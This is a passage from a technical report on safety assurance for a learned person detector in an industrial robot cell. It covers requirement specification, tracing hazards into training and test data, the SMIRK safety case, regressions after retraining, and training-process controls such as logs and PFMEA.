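A neural network offers no comparable link between detecting a test body and detecting a person. A network trained on people may correctly ignore a cylinder. If the developers add cylinders to the training images, the network will learn to detect them, but that is no evidence that it will detect a kneeling technician. A mannequin in overalls is a better substitute, but the network might respond to its stiff pose or shiny head. Morikawa and Matsubara note that input partition testing doesn't carry over to learned components, so they regard specifying requirements as the fundamental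 issue.

The developers could change the safety function to one that a test body represents fairly, such as stopping for any object above a certain size that isn't the robot or its workpiece. But a depth camera with conventional software can do that, so test bodies can specify the whole function mainly where a learned model isn't needed. Stopping for any such object is probably the better design for a cell that can tolerate a stop whenever somebody leaves a box on the floor.

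A builder whose system must distinguish people from boxes has to use a learned model, and how to specify what that model must do is still an unsolved problem. Test bodies can still specify the requirements that depend only on geometry, such as a clear camera view of every corner.

### Using human vision as the reference

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, developed an idea that several of them first published in 2020. If a change to an image doesn't affect a human's decision, it shouldn't affect the machine's decision either. This also contradicts premise 2, because the specification refers to a measurement of what people can do and nobody has to define what they are looking at.

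Testing the rule requires a measure of how much an image has changed. The measure used, $\Delta_v$, runs from 0, for changes that don't visibly degrade the image, to 1, when all the visual information is gone. It is derived from an established formula for image quality rather than from the settings of an image filter, because the same brightness setting can wash out a light image and improve a dark one.

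About 2,000 participants then saw images for 200 milliseconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". Some images were originals. Others had undergone one of eight changes, including blur, noise, artificial frost and altered brightness, which Hu and colleagues selected with the help of a checklist of hazards in computer vision. For each change, they looked for the point at which human performance fell significantly. For frost, accuracy held up to $\Delta_v = 0.84$, which gives this requirement for the machine's accuracy $m$:

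$$m(\text{frosted images with } \Delta_v \le 0.84)\ \ge\ m(\text{original images})$$

A second kind of requirement compares the model's outputs before and after the image is changed. For changes within the range that people tolerate, the model must keep the same output about as often as it does for barely visible changes. Testers can check this without knowing the correct outputs, so they can use any number of unlabelled images.

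None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though several came close to the requirement on unchanged answers. ResNet50, a widely used network, was only 0.45 percentage points less accurate on noisy images than on the originals. It failed because the measurement uncertainty was another percentage point, so the true loss could have been about 1.45 points. Hu and colleagues didn't find the failures surprising, because nobody had trained the models on images covering the whole range that people tolerate.

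*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of image corruption and 16 categories of object. A few models did slightly better than people at particular levels of corruption, but none matched them over the full range. Earlier benchmarks had used five preset strengths for each corruption and missed some of the models' weaknesses. Several types of noise seemed to affect people in much the same way, so one human experiment might be enough to set the limit for all of them.

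For the robot cell, the method would turn vague requirements about lighting, blur and camera noise into precise ones that a program can check. It has several limits.

- **The requirements are relative.** To explain the accuracy rule, Hu and colleagues use a small example in which a network recognises one image in three, both before and after a change in brightness, and passes. A detector that never reported anyone would keep all its answers and pass the second kind of requirement perfectly.
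- **The measure covers only pixel-level changes.** Kneeling down, turning round or moving behind the robot's base changes the shape in the image, and Shen and colleagues leave geometric changes to further research.
- **The limits hold only for one task and one type of image.** The frost limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on a set of much smaller images, so the robot-cell team would need its own experiment with overhead views of people.

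Using people as the reference can also set the standard too low. Hu and colleagues allowed people 200 milliseconds per image to make the comparison with the machine fair, but a safety engineer doesn't need a fair comparison and might reasonably expect the detector to match an attentive guard. And if nobody can make out a technician in dark overalls on a dark floor, the detector can miss that technician too and still meet the requirement. The robot can still hit the technician, so the builder would have to improve the lighting or the clothing.

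### Treating the data set as part of the specification

Delseny and colleagues deny premise 3. They argue that examples can complete a specification that words leave incomplete, and that in some cases data may be the only way to specify the function. They conclude that developers must treat the data set as part of the system's specification. The data set must then meet the usual requirements for a specification, such as correctness, completeness and consistency, and must also represent the real environment. ISO/IEC TR 5469 similarly allows developers to seek completeness through a very detailed specification, data that covers the environment, or both.

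Requirements can be specified by example, as when a customer gives a painter a colour card to show which green a machine should be. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules can only partly define human categories such as "pedestrian", and that examples are needed to supply what the rules leave out. If so, a written definition was never a realistic standard. But while a painter can measure how far a new coat of paint is from the card, nobody can measure how far an untested image of a technician is from the examples in the same way.

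Treating the training images as the whole specification would make verification worthless, because a detector that reproduced their labels would pass despite any gaps in the images. An assessor therefore needs higher-level written requirements against which to judge the images themselves. Salay and colleagues describe such a hierarchy, in which a general requirement to identify pedestrians leads to detailed data requirements, against which developers check the data.

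Training data can also specify behaviour that nobody intended. Delseny and colleagues mention a well-known classifier for wolves and huskies that had learned to use the snow in the background. In the robot cell, if everyone in the training images wears a helmet, the network may learn to rely on helmets. A reviewer can find a mistake in a written requirement by reading it, but this one would be spread over thousands of correctly labelled images. Delseny and colleagues list identifying such behaviour, and deciding whether to accept it, as an open challenge.

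Morikawa and Matsubara suggest another way to turn data into text. A program could learn a short list of if-then rules from the examples. Developers could use these rules as a preliminary specification, and testers could then use them to divide the inputs into groups. This approach could work for a machine with a few meaningful measurements, such as temperature and pressure. For images, the rules would have to refer either to individual pixels, which nobody could interpret, or to things like legs and helmets, which raises the grounding problem again.

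The completeness of the data is the largest gap. Delseny and colleagues think that nobody can guarantee in advance that a set of images represents its environment, although developers can detect some cases where it doesn't. They are more hopeful about tightly controlled settings such as mammography, where all the images show the same part of the body and come from a calibrated process. A fixed camera above 30 square metres of factory floor has more in common with a mammography machine than with a camera on a car, because the angle, the distance and most of the background stay the same. The reply is therefore stronger for the robot cell than for road traffic, though clothes and postures still vary.

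### Ordinary specifications are incomplete too

The remaining reply is that premise 1 is false, because engineers have always worked from incomplete specifications and rely on validation of the finished system to find what the specifications missed. Delseny and colleagues point out that every definition outside mathematics is somewhat ambiguous, although they think the problem is worse where machine learning is most useful.

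Spanfelner and colleagues use an airbag from a court case as an example. An airbag should inflate in an accident, but engineers can't specify "accident" directly, so they specified a certain level of acceleration instead. Other events can produce the same acceleration, and the controller can't distinguish them from accidents, so software that matches the specification perfectly can still fire the airbag when there has been no accident. Comparing the code with the specification will never reveal this mistake, because it was made in translating the purpose into the specification. Spanfelner and colleagues assign such insufficiencies to safety validation.

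Ladkin separates vagueness from inaccuracy. A question is vague if it has no determinate answer in the real world. Whether a medical scan looks "normal" is an example. A network can still answer a vague question accurately, and people establish this through experience and by comparing its answers with expert judgements and patients' later outcomes. For safety, he thinks developers need to know which questions the model will be used to answer, and to argue that it answers those accurately. In the robot cell, the only question is whether anyone is inside. Kurd and colleagues would likewise accept a network that covers only part of the desired function, if the developers have identified and mitigated every hazard for that part.

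This is the strongest reply to the objection, because premise 1 would also rule out many products that people reasonably trust. If assurance required a complete specification of the world a system responds to, neither the neural network nor the airbag could be assured.

The airbag's specification states one doubtful assumption, that accidents and only accidents produce a certain acceleration. Anyone can read that assumption and look for exceptions, such as driving over a deep pothole. Engineers can check everything below it, down to the code, in the normal way. The network's assumptions about people, by contrast, aren't written down anywhere, so testers don't know where to look for exceptions. According to TR 5469, the structure of an ordinary program partly corresponds to the structure of the problem, which makes testing efficient, but most models built from data lack this correspondence.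 Validation of the network therefore has to rely on sampling to find the exceptions.

So a learned model isn't necessarily barred from having SC 2. But the claim that it has SC 2 must depend on tests much more than it would for ordinary software, and an assessor may decide that the tests aren't sufficient evidence. The developers can make the claim depend less on tests by writing down everything that can be specified.

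### The robot-cell requirement in full

Few teams seem to write such specifications. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said that self-driving teams have high-level metrics, such as safety and comfort, but these are "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification". *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) warns that without requirements, any behaviour is acceptable and nobody can test it.

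*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists what a specification for pedestrian detection should cover, including posture, movement, clothing, lighting, occlusion (how much of the person something else hides), and limits on timing and uncertainty. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives specific figures in its safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system. The network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and it must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position and process at least ten images per second.

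The following specification for the robot cell uses invented figures. The last column shows whether testers can check each clause without a human judging what counts as a person.

| Clause | Requirement | Checkable without a human judge? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Function | Signal a stop whenever a person is inside the marked floor area, including anyone there at start-up | No |
| 2. People | Detect adults from 1.40 m to 2.05 m tall, wheelchair users, and people carrying tools or boxes | No |
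| 3. Postures | Detect people standing, walking, bending, crouching, kneeling, sitting, crawling or lying, facing any way, anywhere on the floor | No |
| 4. Clothing | Detect people in any colour, including dark overalls on the dark floor, and in helmets, hoods, welding masks and reflective vests | No |
| 5. Occlusion | Detect people partly hidden by the robot, fixtures, carried objects or other people, down to the area in clause 6 | No |
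| 6. Minimum visible area | Detect a person when the camera can see at least 0.02 m² of them; the layout must ensure that it always can | **Yes**, for the layout |
| 7. Light | Work from 200 to 2,000 lux at floor level; signal a stop outside this range | **Yes**, for the stop outside the range |
| 8. Image quality | Keep the same answer under changes in brightness, blur and noise that people tolerate | **Yes** |
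| 9. Response time | Signal within 0.3 s of the minimum visible area crossing the boundary | **Yes**, for the processing time |
| 10. Reset | Keep the stop signal on until someone resets it from outside the cell | **Yes** |
| 11. Permitted misses | Miss no more than one entry in 120,000, under each condition in clauses 2 to 5 and 7 | No |
| 12. Unneeded stops | Signal no more than once in 100 hours while the cell is empty and locked | **Yes** |

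The minimum visible area of 0.02 m² is roughly the area of a head seen from above. A standing adult covers about 0.1 m² from that angle, so up to 80% of the person may be hidden. A hand can be smaller than this minimum, so the safety manual must require a fence or enough distance to keep people from reaching the robot from outside the boundary.

Testers can check the layout part of clause 6 with a test body, such as a cylinder 20 cm across and 20 cm high, which is smaller than an adult's torso. They place it at points all over the floor and at several heights, move the robot arm through its positions, and check that the camera can always see at least 0.02 m² of the cylinder. Any line of sight that reaches the cylinder would also reach a person whose body filled the same space, so here the result carries over to people. If the cylinder disappears behind the robot's base, the builder has to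 move the camera or fence off that spot.

For clause 8, a program alters the images and compares the network's answers. People have to judge images only once, in the experiment that sets the tolerated range. For clause 9, testers can time the detector from receiving an image to setting its output. If the network needs several images to recognise someone and takes more than 0.3 s, that counts as a miss under clause 11.

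Clause 10 covers a detector whose output for the same object changes over time. In 2018, the sensors of an Uber test car detected a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, before the car killed her. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* recounts that the software didn't settle on one class of object for her, and so couldn't predict her path. In the robot cell, a single detection stops the robot until somebody resets it, and testers can confirm this with any image that triggers the signal. The clause doesn't protect a person whom the network never detects.

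The clauses marked "No" need less human judgement than it might seem. If testers send a colleague into the cell to kneel behind the base, they know a person is there without interpreting an image. It is harder to judge whether clauses 2 to 5 list everything that matters. Kneeling is in the table because somebody thought of it, and no test can show that the list of postures is complete.

### The permitted misses

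IEC 61508 gives no permitted miss rate for a learned model, but the hardware limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour is a sensible ceiling, since a missed person is in as much danger as one whose camera has failed. Suppose the team reserves half of it for the network and expects ten entries a week, or 10/168 per hour. The permitted probability $p$ of missing an entry is then:

$$p \le \frac{5\times 10^{-7}}{10/168} \approx 8.4\times 10^{-6}$$

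That is about one entry in 120,000. A busier cell would need a stricter limit. The limit applies to each condition separately, so it holds no matter how often people kneel.

Clause 11 is measured per entry, whereas SMIRK's 7% limit is measured per image, because it applies to the recognition component. If a detector receives six images in 0.3 s, someone kneeling still in dark overalls looks almost the same in all of them, so a network with fixed weights that misses the person in one will probably miss them in all six. A calculation that treated the misses as independent would overlook this. With a 7% miss rate per image, it would put the probability of missing all six at 0.07⁶, or about one in 8.5 million, which would easily meet clause 11.

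The team also has to fix the detection threshold before testing. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors that search for missing people from the air, sets one threshold per model and data set using clean images and keeps it for all 28 test conditions. A rescue team has to commit to one threshold before a mission, so adjusting it for each condition would make a detector look better than it would be in the field. *AegisBench* uses the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances missed people against false detections. In the robot cell a miss is far worse than an unneeded stop, so the team should instead take the highest threshold that satisfies clause 11 and then check whether the detector also satisfies clause 12.

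Without clause 12, the team could set the threshold to zero, so that the detector would never miss anyone but the robot could not move. Frequent unneeded stops are also a hazard because they tempt operators to bypass the detector. Salay and colleagues suggest filtering out false detections with partial specifications, such as a rule that no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall. Such a filter can help with clause 12, but it can't prevent a miss because it only removes detections.

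Car makers can ease a requirement like clause 11 by using several sensors and algorithms in parallel. Another engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* said that these are very unlikely all to miss the same pedestrian, so each can have a reasonable requirement. The robot cell has only one network, which must meet the whole limit by itself.

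## Tracing safety requirements into training and test data

The robot cell's specification has a clause on crouching people. No line of code in the learned model implements this clause, so the developers have to trace it into the training and test images instead.

### Forward and backward traceability

Forward traceability in IEC 61508-3 means checking that the design, code and tests all address each requirement. Backward traceability means checking that each of these later items traces back to a requirement. For the light curtain, a forward check might show that nobody wrote a test for two dark scans. A backward check might find a line of code, left over from another product, that ignores the top beam.

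Developers can trace images in both directions. To trace forward, they check whether the training and test sets contain images of each hazard. To trace backward, they ask why each batch of images is there. A batch left over from a trade fair, in which everyone wears a suit, would influence the weights just as a planned batch does. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 puts critical emphasis on two-way links between each AI safety requirement and its data requirements.

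Annex A of ISO/IEC TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) describes only one traceability step as difficult, the step from the system's safety requirements to the model's, where the specification problem arises.

### Attributes and coverage

A data requirements specification states which images the developers need, how to collect and label them, and how to divide them into sets. It starts from the hazard analysis. In clause 9.3.3 of TR 5469, ISO and IEC give four criteria:

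- a) The data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis.
- b) For each risk, the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it.
- c) For each of those situations, there are enough test data, and they are diverse enough.
- d) The results stay stable under variations that a person would regard as the same situation.

Suppose the hazard is that the arm strikes a person crouching behind the fixture that holds the workpiece. Criterion a) requires images of this scene, and b) requires them to vary in clothing and lighting. Under c), 600 images of one colleague would not be enough. Criterion d) applies to the trained model as well as the data, since it is not met if the model stops detecting the person when they turn their head.

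*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires developers to consider whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the robot cell, relevant images come from an overhead camera at the right height. Complete data cover the whole operating domain, accurate data have correct labels, and balanced data contain enough of the rarer cases. This list overlaps with the four ISO and IEC criteria, but those leave out accuracy because ISO and IEC assume that test data have clear, correct answers. The robot-cell team therefore needs a separate requirement for label accuracy.

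So that these requirements can be checked, the team records attributes for each image, such as posture, clothing and light. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends finding gaps with guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong", a method borrowed from hazard studies. For the crouching person, the team uses these words to ask what would happen if there were no images in dim light, or if the labels marked the toolbox instead of the person.

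The same paper gives sample requirements with pass and fail tests, which show how easily a checkable requirement can miss its purpose. One is for at least 10,000 fully labelled images. Another allows pedestrians to be up to 70% hidden, with test cases at 69.9%, 70.0% and 70.1%. A data set of 10,000 fully labelled images in which every pedestrian is fully visible would pass both. The robot-cell team should instead set a minimum number of images for each degree of occlusion.

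The number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. In an example from AMLAS, 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion give 16,856 combinations. The eight postures in the robot cell's specification, combined with 12 floor zones, five kinds of clothing, three light levels and three degrees of occlusion, give 4,320.

Annex C of TR 5469 suggests pair-wise coverage for applications with middle-level requirements, meaning that every pair of values from different attributes occurs together somewhere in the data. This could take little more than 96 recordings, the number of pairs of posture and zone. But the data might then show someone crouching behind the fixture, someone crouching in dark overalls and someone in dark overalls behind the fixture, without ever showing someone crouching behind the fixture in dark overalls. Stricter rules,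 such as covering every set of three values, are an option for high-level requirements. The team should cover every combination for its worst hazards and use pair-wise coverage for the rest.

### Collection, labels and separate sets

Recording the images can introduce a new fault. Crouching beside a moving robot is unsafe, so the team will probably park the arm before photographing anyone there. If the arm is parked in every image with a person and extended in every empty one, the network may learn to recognise a parked arm instead of a person. The collection rules should therefore require many arm positions, both with and without people. AMLAS also requires a log of collection decisions, which should include the decision to park the arm.

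TR 5469 gives an example policy in which two people label each image independently and a third labels a random 10%. How labellers settle disagreements can also affect a model's errors. AMLAS cites a study of eye scans in which errors fell by 30% when three specialists agreed on each label together instead of taking a majority vote.

Careful checking still leaves some errors. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), researchers corrected the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a public set of driving images, then inspected 200 random images and found two more pedestrians, a miss rate of about 0.5%. This is good labelling, but the miss rate is more than 600 times the robot cell's limit of one missed entry in 120,000. A second annotator may not help much, because a technician who is nearly invisible in an image is hard for anyone to spot.

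The team can avoid much of this problem by taking labels from the recording plan. If the plan has a colleague crouching behind the fixture from 10:05 to 10:07, every image from those two minutes is labeled as containing a person, even if the person isn't visible. Annotators then only have to mark where the person is.

The training and test sets must also be independent. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, developers often violate this requirement by splitting consecutive video frames between the sets, even though neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Some developers search for such overlaps by comparing image fingerprints, but almost all images from a fixed camera look alike. The robot-cell team should divide the data by person and by recording session. If the company wants to sell the detector for other cells, the test set needs data from cells that are not in the training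 set.

*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) conflicts with this rule by suggesting that the data sets used to fine-tune a model can also serve as formal references for testing it. A model could do well on such a test by memorising its training images. AMLAS instead hides the verification data from the developers, who might otherwise fix the model's errors on individual images without fixing the kind of failure behind them. The pipeline paper does describe a useful way to get from hazards to data, in which developers list what could be harmed and how, write concrete scenarios and generate simulated images of them.

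Configuration control must also cover the labels and the split into training and test sets. Correcting a label creates a new version of the data, and earlier test results apply only to the old version.

### The SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* contains a complete published trace for the simulated pedestrian braking system. A matrix links 12 requirements on the learned component to 19 data requirements. For example, it links the requirement to estimate pedestrians' positions to within 50 centimetres to three data requirements about drawing boxes and one about covering all distances.

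Some links are missing or wrong. The matrix leaves out one of the 20 data requirements listed in the text, which calls for images both with and without pedestrians. The limit on missed pedestrians within 50 metres has no link to the requirement for partly hidden pedestrians. The test plan wrongly links the group of partly hidden pedestrians to the requirement on viewing angles. These are small mistakes by a careful team, but they show that somebody has to check the trace itself.

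The engineers generated the data with scripts in a driving simulator. They ran 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, 4,928 in total, and added 100 scenarios with shapes such as cones and cubes. The data took up about 185 GB. No project partner volunteered to host it for the long term, so the team had to negotiate with a national AI centre. Before a project ends, a manufacturer should settle who will store its data.

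Each pedestrian figure appears in only one data set. The training set contains a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual clothes and a businessman, while the verification set contains a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. This separation is stricter than most, but the three adults in the training set cannot meet the requirement to represent every type of pedestrian. Only the three sets taken together meet it, whereas under AMLAS each set should satisfy the data requirements.

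An independent team used 208,884 verification images to test the network, first by itself and then with an anomaly detector, a second network that rejects objects unlike those in the training data. The detector was meant to stop the car from braking for cones and cubes.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% (165) | 3.2% (2,927) |
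| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% (330) | 0.015% (23) |

The network alone produced too many false detections. The combination met both limits but missed nearly 18 times as many nearby pedestrians. In the published breakdown, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were of the construction worker, probably because nobody in the training data wore work clothes. This would be a serious fault in a factory, where most people wear them.

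The averages also hide a weakness in detecting pedestrians partly outside the picture. The network alone missed 165 of 1,031 such pedestrians, or 16%. Its total number of misses within 50 metres was also 165, so most of those were probably in this group. The requirement still passed because its 7% limit applied to the average. The robot cell's limit applies under each condition, which would have exposed the problem.

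The engineers also tested the whole braking system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations to give complete pair-wise coverage. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. However, the 25 scenarios cannot cover every pair, because six kinds of pedestrian and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs. Only one scenario has a pedestrian heading straight for the car, and it ended in a collision.

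SMIRK doesn't test labelling control, because the simulator supplies the correct labels.

### A trace for the crouching person

The robot-cell team can trace the crouching hazard as follows. All figures are invented.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The arm strikes a person crouching behind the fixture |
| Requirements | Clauses 3, 4, 5, 7 and 11: posture, clothing, occlusion, light, permitted misses |
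| Attributes | Crouching, behind the fixture, three kinds of clothing, two light levels |
| Data requirement | At least 900 training and 600 test images per combination, with different people in each set |
| Label rule | A box around the visible part of the person; the recording plan determines whether anyone is present |

The next table continues the trace to the images and the test result. Suppose the annotators first labelled the images by eye, and the team later compared the test labels with the recording plan.

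| Clothing | Light | Training images | Test images | Wrong test labels | Misses before correction | Misses after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light shirt | Bright | 1,800 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light shirt | Dim | 1,750 | 600 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dark overalls | Bright | 1,600 | 600 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Dark overalls | Dim | 1,500 | 600 | 9 | 5 | 12 |
| Reflective vest | Bright | 1,200 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
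| Reflective vest | Dim | 900 | **0** | none | **no result** | **no result** |

In nine test images, the annotators overlooked a person wearing dark overalls in dim light and marked the cell as empty. The network also missed the person in seven of these images, and the test script counted those seven results as correct. Across the whole table, label errors hid half of the 16 misses.

The last row has training images but no test images, so nobody knows how the detector handles a reflective vest in dim light. An overall figure of 16 misses in 3,000 images would hide both this gap and the fact that 12 of the misses are in one row. The rows with zero misses are also weak evidence, because 600 images are too few to show that the detector misses fewer than one entry in 120,000.

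### Where the trace breaks

A line of code in the light curtain implements a particular requirement. Training on the 1,500 images of dark overalls in dim light, however, slightly changes nearly every weight in the network. The network also uses those weights to detect people in vests, so no part of it is specific to dark overalls.

The link from a hazard to its training images therefore records what the developers intended, but doesn't show that the images had that effect. Clause 9.2.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains that developers normally design safety measures so that they don't interfere with each other, and can then test each one separately. They can't do this with training data, where images added for one risk also affect the measures against others. AMLAS also states that data alone cannot guarantee that a model meets its safety requirements.

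If the team adds 3,000 images of dark overalls, then, it may lose people in light shirts. Researchers measure such losses with the negative flip rate, which *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines as the share of test images that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{NFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(\hat{y}_i^{\,\mathrm{old}}=y_i,\ \hat{y}_i^{\,\mathrm{new}}\neq y_i\big)$$

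Here $y_i$ is the correct answer for image $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is a model's answer, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, retrained image classifiers after adding new categories and tested them on the old ones. On ImageNet, a large public image collection, 9.15% of the test images flipped from right to wrong, and the error rate on the old categories rose from 25.55% to 28.40%. The best countermeasure reduced the flips to 6.02%. In a second comparison, the error rate fell to 22.32% but 6.14% of the images still flipped, so a better average doesn't rule out new failures.

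These figures don't transfer directly to the robot cell. ImageNet classifiers make far more errors than an acceptable person detector would, and the robot-cell team would add images of people, not a new category. Some flips also come from the randomness of training. But *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes high negative flip rates when developers simply retrain on old and new data together, even though the new model is more accurate overall. With a limit of one miss in 120,000, even a very small flip rate would break the requirement.

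Medical studies provide evidence about groups, which correspond more closely to the rows of the trace table. In *When More is Less* (2023), adding images from a second source lowered accuracy for the worst-served group in 43% of cases, even when the new images came from the same source as the test data. Rolf, Packer and colleagues call such effects "negative data externalities" in *Striving for data-model efficiency* (2022).

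The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) used one rule to choose additional hospital data, and the worst group's accuracy rose from 0.583 to 0.833 at one hospital but fell from 0.750 to 0.500 at another, probably because the samples were small. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) found that the amount of data added for a group did not predict how that group's results would change. The robot-cell team therefore can't assume doubling the images in a weak row will improve its results.

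People can also lose protection when the model's assessment of them hasn't changed. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examined a hospital model that raised alerts for its highest-scoring patients. After the model gained laboratory results as an input, it flagged far fewer of the admitted patients who had none. Freezing the original model and adding a separate term for the laboratory results kept those patients in the same order, but others moved above them, and the model flagged only 7.3% of them. The robot-cell detector doesn't rank people, but if the team raised its threshold after retraining to reduce unneeded stops, a crouching technician with an unchanged score could fall below it.

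Engineers can sometimes prevent a particular regression. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) updated a classifier of car images at Fujitsu and suppressed regressions for one chosen class by changing what the repair method optimised. They still describe regressions as difficult to control, because the updates depend on data. The robot cell would need this protection for every row of its trace at once.

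The test results in a trace therefore apply to only one set of weights. After retraining, the robot-cell team has to repeat the tests for every hazard, including those whose images it didn't change.

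## Controlling training, model selection and retraining

Two engineers can train quite different detectors from the same images and labels if, for example, one picks a larger network, penalises misses more heavily or trains for longer. In conventional software, decisions like these are part of the design, and IEC 61508-3 requires developers to verify the design against the requirements. The 61508 Association tells assessors to look for evidence that a design can reach the required safety performance, is testable and readable, and can be modified safely. Nobody can read a network's weights, but the training choices fill only a page or two, and a reviewer can question each of them.

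### Recording the training choices

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* requires a model development log that documents and justifies every key decision, including the choice of training framework, and explains how each decision affects performance or robustness. Its argument template contains separate claims about the type of model, the tuning of its parameters and the development process, all of which cite this log.

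*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* includes a real log of this kind. The engineers used a small version of YOLOv5, an open-source detection network, with 191 layers and about 7.5 million weights, because its maker's published tests suggested a good balance of speed and accuracy. They kept the default loss function and went through the training images ten times in batches of eight. They set the detection threshold at 0.448 using 27,843 other images, on which it gave 0.1% false detections per image. An assessor could follow most of this, but the log gives no reason for ten passes or batches of eight, and the default loss function was somebody else's choice, made for other purposes. At the chosen threshold, the network also made false detections about twice as often on the verification images.

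The log for the robot cell could contain the following entries. Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before a training run, such as how far each step moves the weights.

| Decision | Invented choice | What an assessor needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A network with 7 million weights | The alternatives, their misses in each condition and their running time on the cell's computer |
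| Loss function | A miss costs ten times as much as a false detection | The formula, the reason for the factor of ten and the results with other factors |
| Augmentation | Mirroring, rotating, cropping and darkening | The range of each change, and a check that the labels are still correct afterwards |
| Hyperparameters | Step size, batch size and others | Every combination the team tried, and the images it used to compare them |
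| Stopping rule | Stop when the worst condition hasn't improved for ten passes | The rule, dated before the run, and an error curve for each condition |
| Choice of model | The candidate with the fewest misses in its worst condition | The number of candidates, all their results and any departure from the rule |

Some of these decisions interact. A common loss function with an extra weight $\alpha$ on missed people is:

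$$\ell(f,y)=-\alpha\,y\log f-(1-y)\log(1-f)$$

Suppose the network can't distinguish between certain dark images, and a share $p$ of them contain a person. The score that minimises the average loss for these images is:

$$f=\frac{\alpha p}{\alpha p+1-p}$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $p=0.1$, the best score is 0.1, so all of these images fall below the threshold of 0.5 and are ignored. With $\alpha=10$, the best score is 0.53 and the robot stops. The team could get much the same result by keeping $\alpha=1$ and lowering the threshold to 0.09. The log should therefore justify $\alpha$ and the threshold together, because an engineer who later changes an odd-looking threshold without knowing about $\alpha$ could undo the protection.

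Somebody independent also has to review these decisions. At SIL 2, the 61508 Association allows either an independent person or an independent department. The department is the better choice when the design is complex, the technology is new or the company lacks experience with similar designs, and all three apply to a company building its first machine-learning person detector.

### Looking for failures in the training process

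Clause 11.5.3 of TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) suggests using a process failure mode and effects analysis (PFMEA) to find and eliminate sources of bias and limitation in offline training. The clause is only a few lines long and gives no example. The clause before it lists the areas to examine: the data sets, the model, the learning process and the connection between the machine-learning and safety lifecycles.

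Engineers often rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. The rows below use invented ratings to show how this could look for the robot cell.

| Step | Failure and cause | Effect | Rating before | New control | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Cropping cuts off most of a person, and the script deletes the label because the remaining box is small | The network learns to ignore people who are partly hidden | 9 × 6 × 8 = 432 | Keep the label if at least 0.02 m² of the person is visible; have someone view 200 altered images | 9 × 2 × 4 = 72 |
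| Stopping | Training ends when the average error levels off, while the error for dark overalls is still falling | The detector misses people in dark overalls | 9 × 5 × 7 = 315 | Plot each condition separately and apply the stopping rule to the worst | 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 |
| Export | An engineer copies the weights of the wrong candidate to the converter | The cell runs a model that nobody has verified | 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 | Record a checksum in the test report and compare it on the device | 9 × 3 × 1 = 27 |

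The severity is 9 throughout because each failure can lead to the same injury. The products only help the team decide what to fix first, and they aren't probabilities.

In the first two rows, every program works as its author intended, so evidence about the tools wouldn't reveal the problem. That alone makes the PFMEA worth doing. However, it still depends on someone thinking of each failure, and it is little help with a run in which nothing goes wrong but the network still learns something unwanted.

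### Automotive SPICE for learning

Morikawa and Matsubara saw no standardised process for controlling risk during training and retraining, so they adapted Automotive SPICE by writing down what each of its main practices would mean for a learned component. Their published excerpt covers architectural design. In it, the practice "Develop software architectural design" means writing a document that sets out the number of layers, the type of optimiser (the method that adjusts the weights) and the type of training data. If the developers split the component into several elements, they must assign requirements to each and define the interfaces between them. They also keep evidence for every practice and explain it to an independent authority.

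Some of the adaptations lack detail. For example, the practice of evaluating alternative architectures becomes "The design policy is evaluated", which doesn't specify what to compare or on which data. The robot-cell team would need to add those details from its own log.

Morikawa and Matsubara also rated their process against four activities that functional safety standards call for and that are difficult to carry out for learned components. They did the same for four techniques that help people understand models, such as LIME, which estimates which parts of an input led to a particular output. The ratings are based on their own judgement rather than on tests.

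| Activity | Tailored learning process | The four explanation techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the requirements | No help | Three help partly |
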